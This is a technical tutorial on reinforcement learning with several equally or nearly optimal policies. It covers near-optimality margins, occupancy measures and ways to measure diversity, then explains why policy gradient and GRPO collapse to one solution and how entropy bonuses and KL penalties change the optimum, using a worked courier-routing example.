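# Learning Many Near-Optimal Policies from One Reward Function

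## What does it mean for many policies to be equally good?

In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a robot or a language model, learns from a numerical reward which actions to take. Most methods produce a single policy, or way of behaving, but many tasks have several good ones. For example, a courier may be able to reach the same door in the same time by two different streets, and a mathematical problem may have more than one correct solution. Some researchers therefore train a collection of good policies. They hope this will help the agent cope better with change, or let a person choose among the policies when the reward does not fully specify what is wanted. Whether it does either depends on how "equally good" and "different" are defined, and the literature uses more than one definition of each.

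### States, actions and returns

Researchers usually model such a task as a Markov decision process, which *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes* (Milani Fard and Pineau, 2014) defines in full. At each moment the environment is in some state, which contains everything about the past that matters for the future. The agent takes an action, receives a reward, and moves to a next state, which may depend partly on chance. One run of the task is an episode, and the total reward over an episode is the return, though many papers give later rewards less weight. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each state. Because chance can affect the return, researchers judge a policy by its expected return, the average over many episodes.

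A courier can leave a depot by the north or south road. Each road ends in a fork, where the courier turns left or right. The reward comes only at the end of the trip.

| Route | At the depot | At the fork | Outcome | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | north | left | on time | 1.0 |
| B | south | left | on time | 1.0 |
| C | north | right | slightly late | 0.9 |
| D | south | right | parcel never arrives | 0 |

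A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state. For example, "north at the depot, left at either fork" produces route A. A stochastic policy chooses its action at random. A courier who tosses a fair coin at the depot and then always turns left will drive A on about half the days and B on the rest, for an expected return of 1.0. The reward gives no reason to prefer A, B or any mixture of the two.

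### How close to the best is close enough

*One Solution is Not All You Need* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines near-optimality by an absolute margin: a policy qualifies if its expected return is within ε (epsilon) of the best possible. With ε at 0.1, the threshold is 0.9, so A, B and C qualify, C only just, and D does not. *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO* (Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues, 2022) instead requires at least a fraction α (alpha) of the best return. The same three routes pass with α at 0.9, but only A and B pass at 0.95. *Discovering Diverse Nearly Optimal Policies with Successor Features* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) points out that lowering the fraction generally lets in more policies and so allows more variety.

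The two definitions agree here only because the best return is 1. If every reward were ten times larger, C would earn 9 against a best of 10. It would still pass the 90 per cent test, but its gap of 1 would far exceed the margin of 0.1. Subtracting 2 from each of the original returns instead gives −1, −1, −1.1 and −2. The ranking is unchanged, and the absolute margin still admits A, B and C. But 90 per cent of −1 is −0.9, which no route reaches, so even the best policies fail the fractional test. *Quality-Diversity Actor-Critic* (2024) therefore describes the fractional rule with the condition that the reference return is positive.

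In practice, nobody knows the best return in advance. Kumar and colleagues first train an ordinary agent and treat its highest return as the optimum. DOMiNO trains one policy in the set on the task reward alone and measures the others against it. If the reference agent performs poorly, every other policy has to meet a lower standard.

An expected return can also hide occasional failures. A courier who drives A nine times in ten and D the tenth time has an expected return of 0.9, the same as one who always drives C, but one in ten of the first courier's parcels never arrives. Both methods apply their threshold to each policy in the collection rather than to the collection's average, which at least excludes a policy that always drives D.

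### Lists, action sets and distributions

"Several good policies" can refer to different kinds of objects. The simplest is a list of complete policies. For example, the list at a margin of 0.1 is A, B and C.

A set-valued policy gives a set of acceptable actions for each state and lets someone else choose among them, such as a doctor choosing among treatments. Milani Fard and Pineau, who call it a non-deterministic policy, score it by its worst case, the expected return if the user always chooses the worst permitted action. The courier, for example, might be allowed to go north or south at the depot, left or right at the north fork, and only left at the south fork. The worst-case return is then 0.9. Allowing a right turn at the south fork as well would lower it to 0.

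In this example the action sets allow exactly the routes on the list, but the two differ once small losses add up. Suppose the courier makes two deliveries in a row and can use A or C for each. The best total is 2.0, and a margin of 0.1 admits A twice, A then C, or C then A, but not C twice, which earns 1.8. No choice of action sets captures "C at most once". To keep the guarantee, the designer has to remove C from one of the two deliveries, which also excludes a policy within the margin. Masood and Doshi-Velez (2019) object more generally in *Diversity-Inducing Policy Gradient* that action sets can be too restrictive when good performance requires coordinated choices across states. A list avoids this problem but can become enormous. Twenty two-way forks give more than a million deterministic policies to list, while the action-set approach needs only twenty short sets.

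Finally, a probability distribution over policies assigns a probability to each whole policy, such as 0.4 to A, 0.4 to B and 0.2 to C. In *MDP Planning as Policy Inference*, Tolpin (2026) builds a policy posterior, a distribution in which a policy's probability rises with its expected return.

### Choosing once or choosing at every visit

A distribution over policies differs from a stochastic policy in when the random choice is made. *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Hazan, Kakade and colleagues, 2018) defines mixtures in which the agent draws one policy at the first step and follows it to the end. With a stochastic policy, the agent may draw a new action every time it visits a state. Researchers often represent a distribution over policies with a single network, called a latent-conditioned policy, that takes an extra input besides the state. The agent draws that input when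 an episode begins and keeps it for the whole episode, as *Diverse Policies Converge in Reward-free Markov Decision Processes* (Lin, Huang and Tu, 2023) describes.

For the four routes, the timing makes no difference because the courier passes each junction at most once and can reach each fork by only one road. It matters when a state can recur. In Tolpin's example, retold for the courier, the courier can go or wait at a barrier. Going earns 1 and ends the episode. Waiting earns nothing; half the time the courier stays at the barrier, and half the time the shift ends. A courier who tosses a fair coin once, and then always goes or always waits, has an expected return of 1/2. A courier who tosses the coin at every visit sometimes waits and then goes, so the expected return V satisfies V = 1/2 + (1/2)(1/2)V, which gives V = 2/3.

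The two kinds of randomness are nevertheless closely related through a policy's occupancy, which is how often, on average, it visits each state and takes each action there. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, prove that, under a mild condition, some memoryless stochastic policy has the same occupancy as any given policy, including one that the agent draws once per episode. At the barrier, a committed waiter makes two visits on average and a committed goer makes one, so choosing between them with one fair coin toss per episode yields on average one "wait" and half a "go". The memoryless policy with the same occupancy therefore waits with probability two thirds, rather than one half, and goes with probability one third, and its expected return is again 0.5.

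*Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy Identification in Online CMDPs* (2023) shows the converse for episodes of fixed length: a single draw among deterministic policies at the start can reproduce the occupancy of any memoryless policy. The two kinds of randomness can therefore achieve the same expected returns, but they differ in which actions occur together in one episode. For example, the memoryless courier sometimes waits and then goes, which the committed courier never does.

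### When two policies count as different

A deterministic policy for the courier can be written as a table of three actions, one for the depot and one for each fork. There are eight possible tables but only four routes. "North, left at the north fork, left at the south fork" and "north, left at the north fork, right at the south fork" both produce route A, because a courier who goes north never reaches the south fork. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) uses the general fact in one of its proofs: deterministic policies that agree in every state they visit have the same occupancy. The two tables would produce different routes only if the courier had to go south, for example because roadworks closed the north road.

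Neural networks can also differ internally while behaving identically. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained several networks on the same demonstrations and used formal verification to compare their actions in every reachable state. They found networks that behaved identically but relied on different features of the input.

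Comparing occupancies removes these spurious differences. Expected return is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward times the occupancy, so policies with equal occupancies have equal expected returns. The reverse does not hold, as A and B show, which is why several distinct solutions are possible. But occupancy does not capture which actions occur together, as at the barrier. Masood and Doshi-Velez compare whole trajectories, the sequences of states and actions in an episode, which preserve that information.

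None of these measures is guaranteed to match human judgement of how different two policies are. Fu, Du and colleagues (2023) show this in *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information*, using a five-by-five grid where an agent travels from the top left corner to the bottom right. Two of their optimal policies zigzag along the diagonal and look alike, while another follows the edge. The two zigzags choose different actions in half of the states they visit, but one zigzag and the edge route disagree only in the starting square, for a score of one eighth. Counting disagreements therefore ranks the similar pair as more different. Comparing occupancy also has a limitation here, because once two routes share no squares, the distance between them does not affect the result. A measure that includes the distance between states agrees with human judgement, giving 5.7 for the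 two zigzags and 11.3 for the zigzag and the edge route.

That repair needs a sensible measure of distance, which is harder to find in richer tasks. In simulated football, an idle defender who moves at random raises a diversity score based on actions without affecting the attack. When Fu and colleagues measured the spread of states instead, a group of policies that kept passing to the same player scored slightly higher than a group with four distinct passing patterns. The researchers finally counted passing routes, a category defined by people.

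Language models raise the same problem. A language model is a policy whose state is the text so far and whose action is the next piece of text. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, note that comparing wording can mistake a rephrasing for a new solution, while asking a second model to judge adds cost and makes the result depend on the judge. They use tasks in which a program can check both whether an answer is correct and which solution it is. Someone still has to write the rule for when two solutions count as the same. In graph colouring, where linked points must have different colours, *Best-of-Depth* (2026) treats colourings that differ only in the names of the colours as one solution, and *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) treats them as two. A triangle with three available colours has one solution under the first rule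 and six under the second, so a model that always gives the same colouring misses no solutions under the first rule and five under the second.

### Entropy and KL divergence

Two quantities from information theory recur throughout this subject. The first, entropy, measures how spread out a distribution is. It is the sum, over all outcomes, of each outcome's probability p times the natural logarithm of 1/p. For a courier who drives routes A and B equally often, entropy is 0.5 × ln 2 + 0.5 × ln 2, or about 0.69. For one who always drives A, it is 0. Entropy doesn't measure how good the routes are. A courier who drives all four routes equally often has the highest possible entropy, about 1.39, but loses a quarter of the parcels.

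Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Suppose a courier initially chooses A and B with equal probability, and training shifts the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence of the new policy from the old is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. Swapping the two distributions gives about 0.51, so the direction matters. If training removes B altogether, the divergence of the new policy from the old is only about 0.69, but the divergence in the opposite direction is infinite because the old policy sometimes chooses B and the new one never does. For the same reason, KL divergence is useless on the grid above, where it is infinite for both the similar pair and the dissimilar pair.

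### Where the interest in several solutions came from

In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman drew attention to sets of models that fit the same data with similar error rates. He called this the Rashomon effect, a name that *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) traces to Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*.

The deliberate search for variety began separately in evolutionary robotics, according to *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* (2018). Researchers described each simulated robot by some feature of its behaviour, such as where it ended up, and rewarded variety in that feature. The resulting field, quality-diversity, looks for as many types of solution as possible and the best example of each (*Data-Efficient Exploration, Optimization, and Modeling of Diverse Designs through Surrogate-Assisted Illumination*, 2017). *Illuminating search spaces by mapping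 elites* (2015) introduced one of its main algorithms, MAP-Elites, which divides a space of user-chosen features into cells and keeps the best solution found in each.

Reinforcement learning researchers took up the aim with their own methods. Kumar and colleagues motivate theirs with the example of a walker who learns several paths through a forest and so can still get through when the shortest is blocked. For language models, d'Aliberti and colleagues give the more practical reason that sampling many answers and picking the best helps little if the answers are all the same.

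## Why does maximising expected reward usually end in one behaviour?

An agent that can see the full state of its environment can maximise expected return with a single deterministic policy. But when several policies tie for the best return, any mixture of them scores just as well. Maximising return therefore doesn't require a single behaviour, and training often ends with one largely because of how learning algorithms adjust probabilities.

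### Why one deterministic policy is enough

Expected return is linear in occupancy because it is the sum of each reward multiplied by how often the agent collects it. Suppose the courier takes route A, which earns 1.0, on a share p of days and route C, which earns 0.9, on the rest. The expected return is p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 0.9. This is a straight line in p, and it is highest at p = 1, where the courier always takes A.

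The argument extends to any finite number of states and actions. The occupancies that an agent can achieve form a solid with flat faces, whose corners are the occupancies of deterministic policies. A linear function on this solid always reaches its maximum at a corner, and sometimes at other points too. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Müller and Cayci, 2024) uses the same geometry when it treats the search for the best policy as a linear programme, the problem of maximising a linear function within flat boundaries.

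If the courier mixes A with B instead, the line is level, and every value of p gives 1.0. Müller and Cayci state the general rule that a policy is optimal exactly when, in every state, it puts all its probability on actions that are optimal there. How it divides the probability among those actions makes no difference. A deterministic policy that picks one of them is optimal, and *Actor-critic is implicitly biased towards high entropy optimal policies* (2021) proves that so is a policy that chooses uniformly among all of them.

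The same holds for a language model with a verifiable reward, which is 1 if an automatic check accepts the answer and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is then the total probability of giving a correct answer. Lochab, Li and Zhang (*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, 2026) point out that a model that always repeats one correct answer and a model that spreads its probability evenly over all correct answers both get the maximum expected reward of 1.

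Maximising expected return rules out near-optimal policies, however small the loss. Each day the courier takes C instead of A reduces the reward by 0.1, so a courier who maximises expected return never takes C.

### When a random policy does better

A deterministic optimum is no longer guaranteed when the agent cannot see the full state. Suppose fog makes two junctions look the same. The courier must turn left at the first and right at the second, and a wrong turn leads back to the same junction. A courier without memory who always turns the same way never arrives, while one who tosses a coin at each junction eventually does. A courier with memory would not need the coin, since they could turn left and then right.

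Opponents can also make randomness worthwhile. If a thief knows the courier's probabilities and waits on the likelier road, a courier who always goes north loses every parcel, while one who tosses a fair coin loses half on average. Randomness helps here because the thief adapts to the courier. A thief with fixed habits is part of the environment, so some deterministic policy is optimal again.

A constraint on averages has a similar effect. Suppose the north road earns 1.0 and the south road 0.8, but the city allows the courier to use the north road on at most half of all trips. The only deterministic policy that obeys the rule always goes south and earns 0.8, while choosing a road at random with equal odds earns 0.9 on average. The constraint cuts through the solid of occupancies and creates new corners that are mixtures of policies.

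Finally, the objective may not be linear in occupancy. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) shows that with an entropy bonus in the objective, the optimal policy gives every action some probability, even bad ones.

### How a small lead grows

None of these exceptions explains why an agent choosing between equally good routes should end up with one. For that, it is necessary to look at the learning algorithm. Policy gradient methods repeatedly adjust a policy's parameters in the direction that most increases expected return. In the simplest case, the agent makes a single choice among several outcomes, and each outcome i has one adjustable number, its logit z_i. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

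p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

The logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities, log(p_i/p_j), is therefore just z_i − z_j.

Let r_i be the reward for outcome i and J the expected reward, Σ_k p_k r_k. Raising z_i slightly increases p_i at the rate p_i(1 − p_i) and decreases every other p_k at the rate p_i p_k. Adding up the effects on J gives

dJ/dz_i = p_i r_i − p_i Σ_k p_k r_k = p_i (r_i − J)

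The difference r_i − J is the outcome's advantage, a_i, which measures how much better it is than the current average. Under gradient flow, an idealisation in which training takes infinitely many tiny steps along the exact gradient, each logit changes at this rate. Subtracting one logit's rate from another's gives the result that Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, state as their Theorem 3.1:

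d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

Each route's logit changes at a rate equal to its advantage multiplied by the probability of taking it. Suppose route C is closed and the courier takes A with probability 0.3, B with 0.2 and D, on which the parcel never arrives, with 0.5. The expected reward is 0.5, so A and B both have an advantage of 0.5. But A's logit rises at a rate of 0.15 and B's at 0.10, because the courier already takes A more often. A therefore pulls ahead of B even though the two are equally good.

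Sinha and colleagues conclude that one outcome's lead in probability reinforces itself until that outcome has all the probability. They illustrate this on a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7, so an agent moving at random tends to reach the first more often. Early in training, the agent reached both destinations, but by the end almost every sampled path led to the first, even with an entropy bonus. As a remedy, they propose inverse probability scaling, which divides each reward by the estimated probability of its outcome.

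The derivation assumes that every outcome has its own logit. In a neural network, outcomes share parameters, so an update that makes one outcome more likely may also raise or lower the probability of others. The equation therefore describes one pressure on the network but does not predict its exact probabilities.

### Slightly worse alternatives

When rewards differ, scaling each action's update by its probability can temporarily favour the wrong action. Mei and colleagues simulated a choice among three actions with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. Starting from probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, training came close to the optimal policy within 100 updates. When they swapped the first two probabilities, the policy moved towards the 0.9 action and needed more than 7,000 updates to move away from it. At the start of the second run, the logit of the 0.9 action rose more than four times as fast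 as that of the best action, because the agent chose it five times as often. *The Value Function Polytope in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports a related pattern in small decision processes, where policy gradient moved from corner to corner of the set of achievable values instead of going straight to the optimum.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) prove in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, though, that given exact gradients and enough time, the probability of every suboptimal component of a mixture goes to zero. They also tested this on a small language model, which they first trained to answer as "Alice" or "Bob" about equally often. Alice answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and Bob did the opposite. After reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, the model almost always answered as Alice. Its accuracy on questions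 labelled B fell from 40 per cent to zero, although they differed from the A questions only in their label.

Whether training should discard a slightly worse option depends on how well the reward measures what matters. In *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, TurnTrout and MichaelEinhorn (2023) gave the example of pizza with a reward of 10 and cookies with a reward of 11. Standard training ends with cookies almost every time, which they considered excessive for such a small difference. They proposed a changed update that would settle at 27 per cent pizza and 73 per cent cookies. One commenter objected that an agent that knows which option is best should nearly always choose it, and gave the example of choosing at random between ice cream and a slap in the face. The objection is correct if the reward captures everything that matters. If whoever set the rewards could have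 been off by 1, there is less reason to discard pizza.

### GRPO and the loss of rare answers

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a policy gradient method for language models that scores each answer against other answers to the same question. The model samples a group of K answers, and an automatic check gives each a reward. GRPO computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Training then makes answers with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. GRPO also limits how much changing an answer's probability can improve the training objective in a single update.

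All the correct answers in a group get the same advantage. Lochab and colleagues nevertheless describe how GRPO can concentrate on one of them, in four steps:

1. **Sampling.** An answer with probability p appears K × p times in a group on average. In groups of eight, a correct answer with probability 0.4 appears 3.2 times on average, and one with probability 0.1 appears 0.8 times.
2. **Amplification.** Each appearance contributes the same push, so the first answer receives four times the total push of the second (Theorem 4.2).
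3. **Divergence.** The expected change in the log-ratio of two correct answers is η × A⁺ × K × (p₁ − p₂), where η is the learning rate and A⁺ the advantage that correct answers share (Theorem 4.3). The more common answer gains, which widens the gap for the next update.
4. **Pruning.** An answer much rarer than one in K usually does not appear in the group at all. With K at 8, an answer with probability 0.01 appears in only about 8 per cent of groups. In the others it gets no push of its own, and it loses probability as other correct answers gain.

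Lochab and colleagues built a toy problem with 20 possible outputs, three of them correct, and ran GRPO on it for 300 steps from three starting points, five times each. When the three correct outputs started in the ratio 4:2:1, the most likely one came to dominate in all five runs, and the entropy among correct outputs ended at about 16 per cent of its maximum. With a milder imbalance of 1.5:1.2:1, the most likely output again dominated every run, and about 32 per cent of the maximum entropy remained. When the three started equally likely, one still came to dominate in every run, but which one varied. It was the first output in three runs and each of the others in one. The total probability of a correct output stayed high throughout, so someone tracking only the success rate would have missed the loss of diversity. Lochab and colleagues propose a fix, UCPO, which adds a penalty for an uneven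 spread among correct answers.

### How fast does one outcome take over?

Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable and argue that the ratio between two outcomes grows exponentially. Their own equation does not support the second claim when rewards are tied. If every success earns 1 and every failure 0, J is the success rate, and every successful outcome has an advantage of 1 − J. The equation becomes

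d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = (p_i − p_j)(1 − J)

The ratio would grow exponentially only if the right-hand side stayed roughly constant or increased. The gap p_i − p_j widens but can never exceed 1, while 1 − J shrinks towards zero as the agent learns to succeed. Once the agent always succeeds, training no longer pushes it towards either outcome.

How much the policy concentrates before that point depends on how quickly failures disappear. Mei and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients, the shortfall in expected reward shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time. They show that the rate cannot be faster when there is a unique best action, and *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) extends this kind of slow convergence to any constant step size. If 1 − J falls like 1/t, the log-ratio grows only like the logarithm of t, so the ratio grows as a power of t.

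A conserved quantity makes it possible to work out the courier's case exactly. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that for any two tied outcomes the difference between exp(−z_i) and exp(−z_j) never changes under gradient flow. The sum of all the logits is constant too. For a courier who starts with A at 0.3, B at 0.2 and D at 0.5, these two facts fix the split between A and B at every success rate:

| Success rate | Probability of A | Probability of B | Ratio of A to B | Training time |
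|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.62 | 0.28 | 2.25 | about 9 |
| 99% | 0.82 | 0.17 | 4.8 | about 65 |
| 99.9% | 0.93 | 0.07 | 12.8 | about 560 |

If the log-ratio had kept growing at its initial rate of 0.05, the ratio at the end would have been over a trillion. It was actually about 13, and B still had a 7 per cent share. With a single failing outcome, as here, the ratio eventually grows like the square root of training time, while with many it grows almost in proportion to training time. The ratio also depends on the starting success rate. A courier who begins with the same 3:2 split but already succeeds 90 per cent of the time reaches a ratio of only about 2.4 by the time the success rate is 99 per cent.

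Even so, the ratio has no upper limit. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that the more likely of two equally rewarded outcomes always increases its lead, and the conserved quantity implies that if one successful outcome starts strictly more likely than the others, it eventually ends up with all the probability. So Sinha and colleagues are right about where exact gradient flow ends, but training that stops at a high success rate can leave considerable variety.

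The same correction applies to GRPO. Lochab and colleagues describe a drift that increases as the gap widens, which is true only while A⁺ stays fixed. In large groups A⁺ is close to the square root of (1 − J)/J, so it falls from 1 at a success rate of 50 per cent to 0.33 at 90 per cent and 0.10 at 99 per cent. It falls more slowly than 1 − J because GRPO divides by a standard deviation that is also shrinking. This division speeds up the change in every logit by the same factor, so with exact averages, a courier training with GRPO would pass through the same rows of the table, but sooner.

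### An algorithm that keeps ties

Collapse depends on the optimisation algorithm, although Sinha and colleagues also describe it as independent of that choice. Natural policy gradient measures the size of a step by how much it changes the policy's probabilities instead of its logits. For a single choice, *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) shows that this removes the factor of p_i, so each logit changes at a rate given by its advantage alone. The log-ratio of two outcomes then changes at the rate r_i − r_j, which is zero when their rewards are tied. The courier who started at 0.3 and 0.2 would keep that 3:2 ratio and finish at 0.6 and 0.4. For full decision processes, Müller and Cayci prove that the exact method converges to the optimal policy closest to the starting one, as measured by a KL divergence weighted by how often the agent visits each state.

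The abstract of Sinha and colleagues' paper gives this second formula, in which the log-ratio follows the difference in rewards, but their theorem has probability times advantage. The two formulas have opposite implications for ties. Under the abstract's formula, probabilities also diverge exponentially whenever rewards differ. Natural policy gradient therefore preserves A and B but eliminates the slightly slower route C exponentially fast, which makes it a poor way to keep near-optimal policies.

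An update without the factor of probability is also harder to run on samples. Morrill, Bowling and colleagues (2022) show in *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* that this factor, in the ordinary update, cancels a correction for how rarely the agent samples an action. Without the factor, the correction remains and the updates vary much more from one sample to the next.

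### What sampling noise adds

Exact gradients average over every possible outcome, but real training estimates them from a limited number of samples. If several correct outcomes start equally likely, exact gradients keep them that way, since p_i − p_j is zero. The toy runs that started at 1:1:1 collapsed anyway, so sampling must have made them unequal. Lochab and colleagues point out that a finite group of samples will eventually contain unequal numbers of the correct answers, and the amplification described above can then increase the difference.

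Noise can move even a policy that already succeeds every time. Suppose the courier takes A and B with probability 1/2 each, and the learning method adjusts the logits after every trip in proportion to the reward. A trip by A earns 1, so A's logit rises by half the learning rate and B's falls by the same amount. A trip by B does the reverse. The changes average to zero, but in any single run they add up to a random walk.

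The size of each step in the walk depends on the current mixture of routes. In *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, Li (2025) shows that it is proportional to √(1 − 2P + C), where P is the probability of the chosen action and C is the sum of the squared probabilities of all actions. With an even split between two routes, this expression equals 0.71. If the courier takes A 99 per cent of the time, it equals only 0.014 after a trip by A. The policy therefore changes quickly while it is balanced and tends to stay where it is once one route dominates.

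GRPO largely avoids this late wandering because it subtracts the group's average reward. When all the answers in a group are correct, every advantage is zero, so the group has no effect. At a success rate of 99 per cent, about 92 per cent of groups of eight are entirely correct. Most of the concentration must therefore happen earlier, while groups still contain both correct and wrong answers.

Lochab and colleagues call the loss of rare answers irreversible, which fairly describes a training run of ordinary length but is less clear in theory. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that, at any constant learning rate, the basic sampled method applied to a single repeated choice will with probability 1 never settle into choosing one action forever. A rare answer can therefore come back, though possibly after an extremely long time. That result does not cover GRPO, whose updates stop when every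 answer in a group gets the same reward. The convergence proof in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) does not show how probability divides among equally good actions, because it assumes that no two actions have the same average reward.

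## Do entropy bonuses and KL penalties keep several solutions alive?

When several policies earn the same reward, adding an entropy bonus or a KL penalty leaves exactly one optimal distribution over outcomes. An entropy bonus grows with the randomness of the policy, so the optimal distribution is even across equally good outcomes but includes some failures. A KL penalty grows as the policy moves away from a reference, usually the same model before training, so the optimal distribution keeps the reference's proportions among equally good outcomes, however uneven they are. Training does not always reach the optimum, and researchers disagree about why.

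### The optimum under an entropy bonus

For a single choice among outcomes with probabilities p_i and rewards r_i, the agent maximises

J(p) = Σ p_i r_i + τ Σ p_i ln(1/p_i)

where the temperature τ (tau) is the weight on entropy. To find the best p, define a second distribution q_i = exp(r_i/τ)/Z, where Z is the sum of exp(r_k/τ) over all outcomes. Taking logarithms gives r_i = τ ln q_i + τ ln Z, and substituting this into the objective gives

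J(p) = τ ln Z − τ KL(p‖q)

The first term does not depend on p. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when p equals q. The unique optimum therefore gives each outcome a probability proportional to exp(reward/temperature). For the courier's four routes, which earn 1.0, 1.0, 0.9 and 0, this works out as follows:

| Temperature | A | B | C | D | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
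| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00002 | almost 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.00002 | 0.98 |
| 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.86 |

Routes A and B are equally likely at every temperature, whatever the courier's habits before training. Route C, which is slightly slower, keeps a useful share of the probability only when the temperature is not much smaller than its shortfall of 0.1. Raising the temperature adds variety but also makes failure more likely, and at temperature 1 about one parcel in nine never arrives.

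A temperature of about 0.14 is still a good compromise for the courier, making C half as likely as A and D about a thousandth as likely as A. This works because the courier has only one way to fail. Suppose instead that a question has a million wrong answers for every correct one. At a temperature of 0.1, a correct answer is about 22,000 times as likely as any particular wrong one, but the wrong answers together have 98 per cent of the probability. The temperature has to be about 0.054 for 99 per cent of answers to be correct.

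The result also depends on what counts as an outcome. If the agent receives the bonus at every step and its moves have no random effects, the optimal policy spreads its probability evenly over paths, but not necessarily over destinations. In Sinha and colleagues' grid, the destination with five times as many paths would get five times as many visits. A language model would likewise favour a solution that it can phrase in many ways over one that it can phrase in few.

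### A theorem that holds only in the limit

Lochab and colleagues argue that the ideal policy for a verifiable reward never gives a wrong answer and spreads its probability evenly over the correct ones. In Theorem 5.2, they state that this policy is the unique optimum under an entropy bonus at every positive temperature below some threshold.

The exponential formula contradicts this. A wrong answer has reward 0, and exp(0/τ) is 1 at any positive temperature, so every wrong answer keeps some probability. With m correct and n wrong answers, the total probability of a wrong answer is n/(n + m exp(1/τ)). For 3 correct and 17 wrong answers, as in the paper's toy problem, this probability is 17 per cent at temperature 0.3 and 0.03 per cent at 0.1. It approaches zero only as the temperature does.

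The first step of the proof is wrong. It moves a small probability ε from wrong answers to a correct one, which raises expected reward by ε, and assumes that entropy changes by at most a fixed multiple of ε. But removing an outcome of probability ε reduces entropy by roughly ε ln(1/ε), and ln(1/ε) grows without limit as ε shrinks. For example, suppose a courier splits trips evenly between A and B at temperature 0.1. Switching one trip in a million to D lowers expected reward by 0.000001 but raises the entropy bonus by about 0.0000014, so the best share for D is above zero. That share is still tiny, because switching one trip in a thousand lowers expected reward by more than it raises the bonus.

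A weaker version of the theorem is correct. At every positive temperature, the optimal policy divides probability evenly among the correct answers it can give, and it approaches the uniform-correct policy as the temperature falls to zero. At zero, the bonus disappears and all policies that give only correct answers are equally optimal again. The error does not affect Lochab and colleagues' method, UCPO, because its penalty depends only on the relative probabilities of correct answers. The uniform-correct policy is the exact optimum of the UCPO objective at any positive penalty weight.

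### Entropy bonuses in practice

In the toy problem, a larger entropy coefficient kept the three correct outputs balanced but moved more probability to the 17 wrong ones, as the formula predicts. Lochab and colleagues also tried four coefficients on a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and measured pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 sampled answers is correct. The best coefficient raised the average across mathematics tests from 81.85 to 82.04 per cent. The smallest coefficient raised the score on one competition, AMC, from 88 to 93 per cent but lowered it on another, AIME, from 63 to 53. The AIME test has only 30 problems, so the drop is three problems. None of these results shows a reliable benefit.

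The entropy bonus also didn't make correct answers more varied. Lochab and colleagues measured the fraction of mathematical expressions in a correct answer that appeared in no other correct answer to the same problem. The average was 0.182 for GRPO and 0.154 for GRPO with an entropy bonus. They point out that this may be because GRPO provides no training signal when every answer in a group is correct, so only the entropy bonus changes the model. The bonus raises the probability of unlikely outputs in general, most of which are wrong.

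### The target of a KL penalty

With a KL penalty, the agent maximises expected reward minus β (beta) times the divergence of its policy from the reference. The same algebra as before gives the optimum, which GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, call the target distribution:

target probability ∝ reference probability × exp(reward/β)

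If the reference is uniform, this is the entropy formula again. Otherwise the reference matters a great deal. Suppose the courier used to take A on 30 per cent of trips, B on 3, C on 27 and D on 40:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Target, β = 1 | 0.42 | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Target, β = 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.00004 |
| Target, β = 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.00004 | almost 0 |

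GX-Chen and colleagues draw two conclusions from the ratio of two outcomes' probabilities in the target, which equals their ratio in the reference multiplied by exp(reward difference/β). The first is that a small reward gap can almost completely exclude the lower-reward outcome, here C. With a gap of 0.1 and a β of 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, the multiplier is exp(100), or about 2.7 × 10^43 (they give 2.6 × 10^43). No realistic reference could offset that. An entropy bonus with the same weight has the same effect.

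The second conclusion is that β does not change the ratio between two solutions with equal rewards, because their multiplier is 1 at every β. The courier took A ten times as often as B before training and does so in every row of the table, so lowering β does not narrow the gap. Lowering β can change the order of B and C, because their rewards differ. When β is above about 0.046, the target favours C because it was more common before training. When β is below that, the target favours B because its reward is higher.

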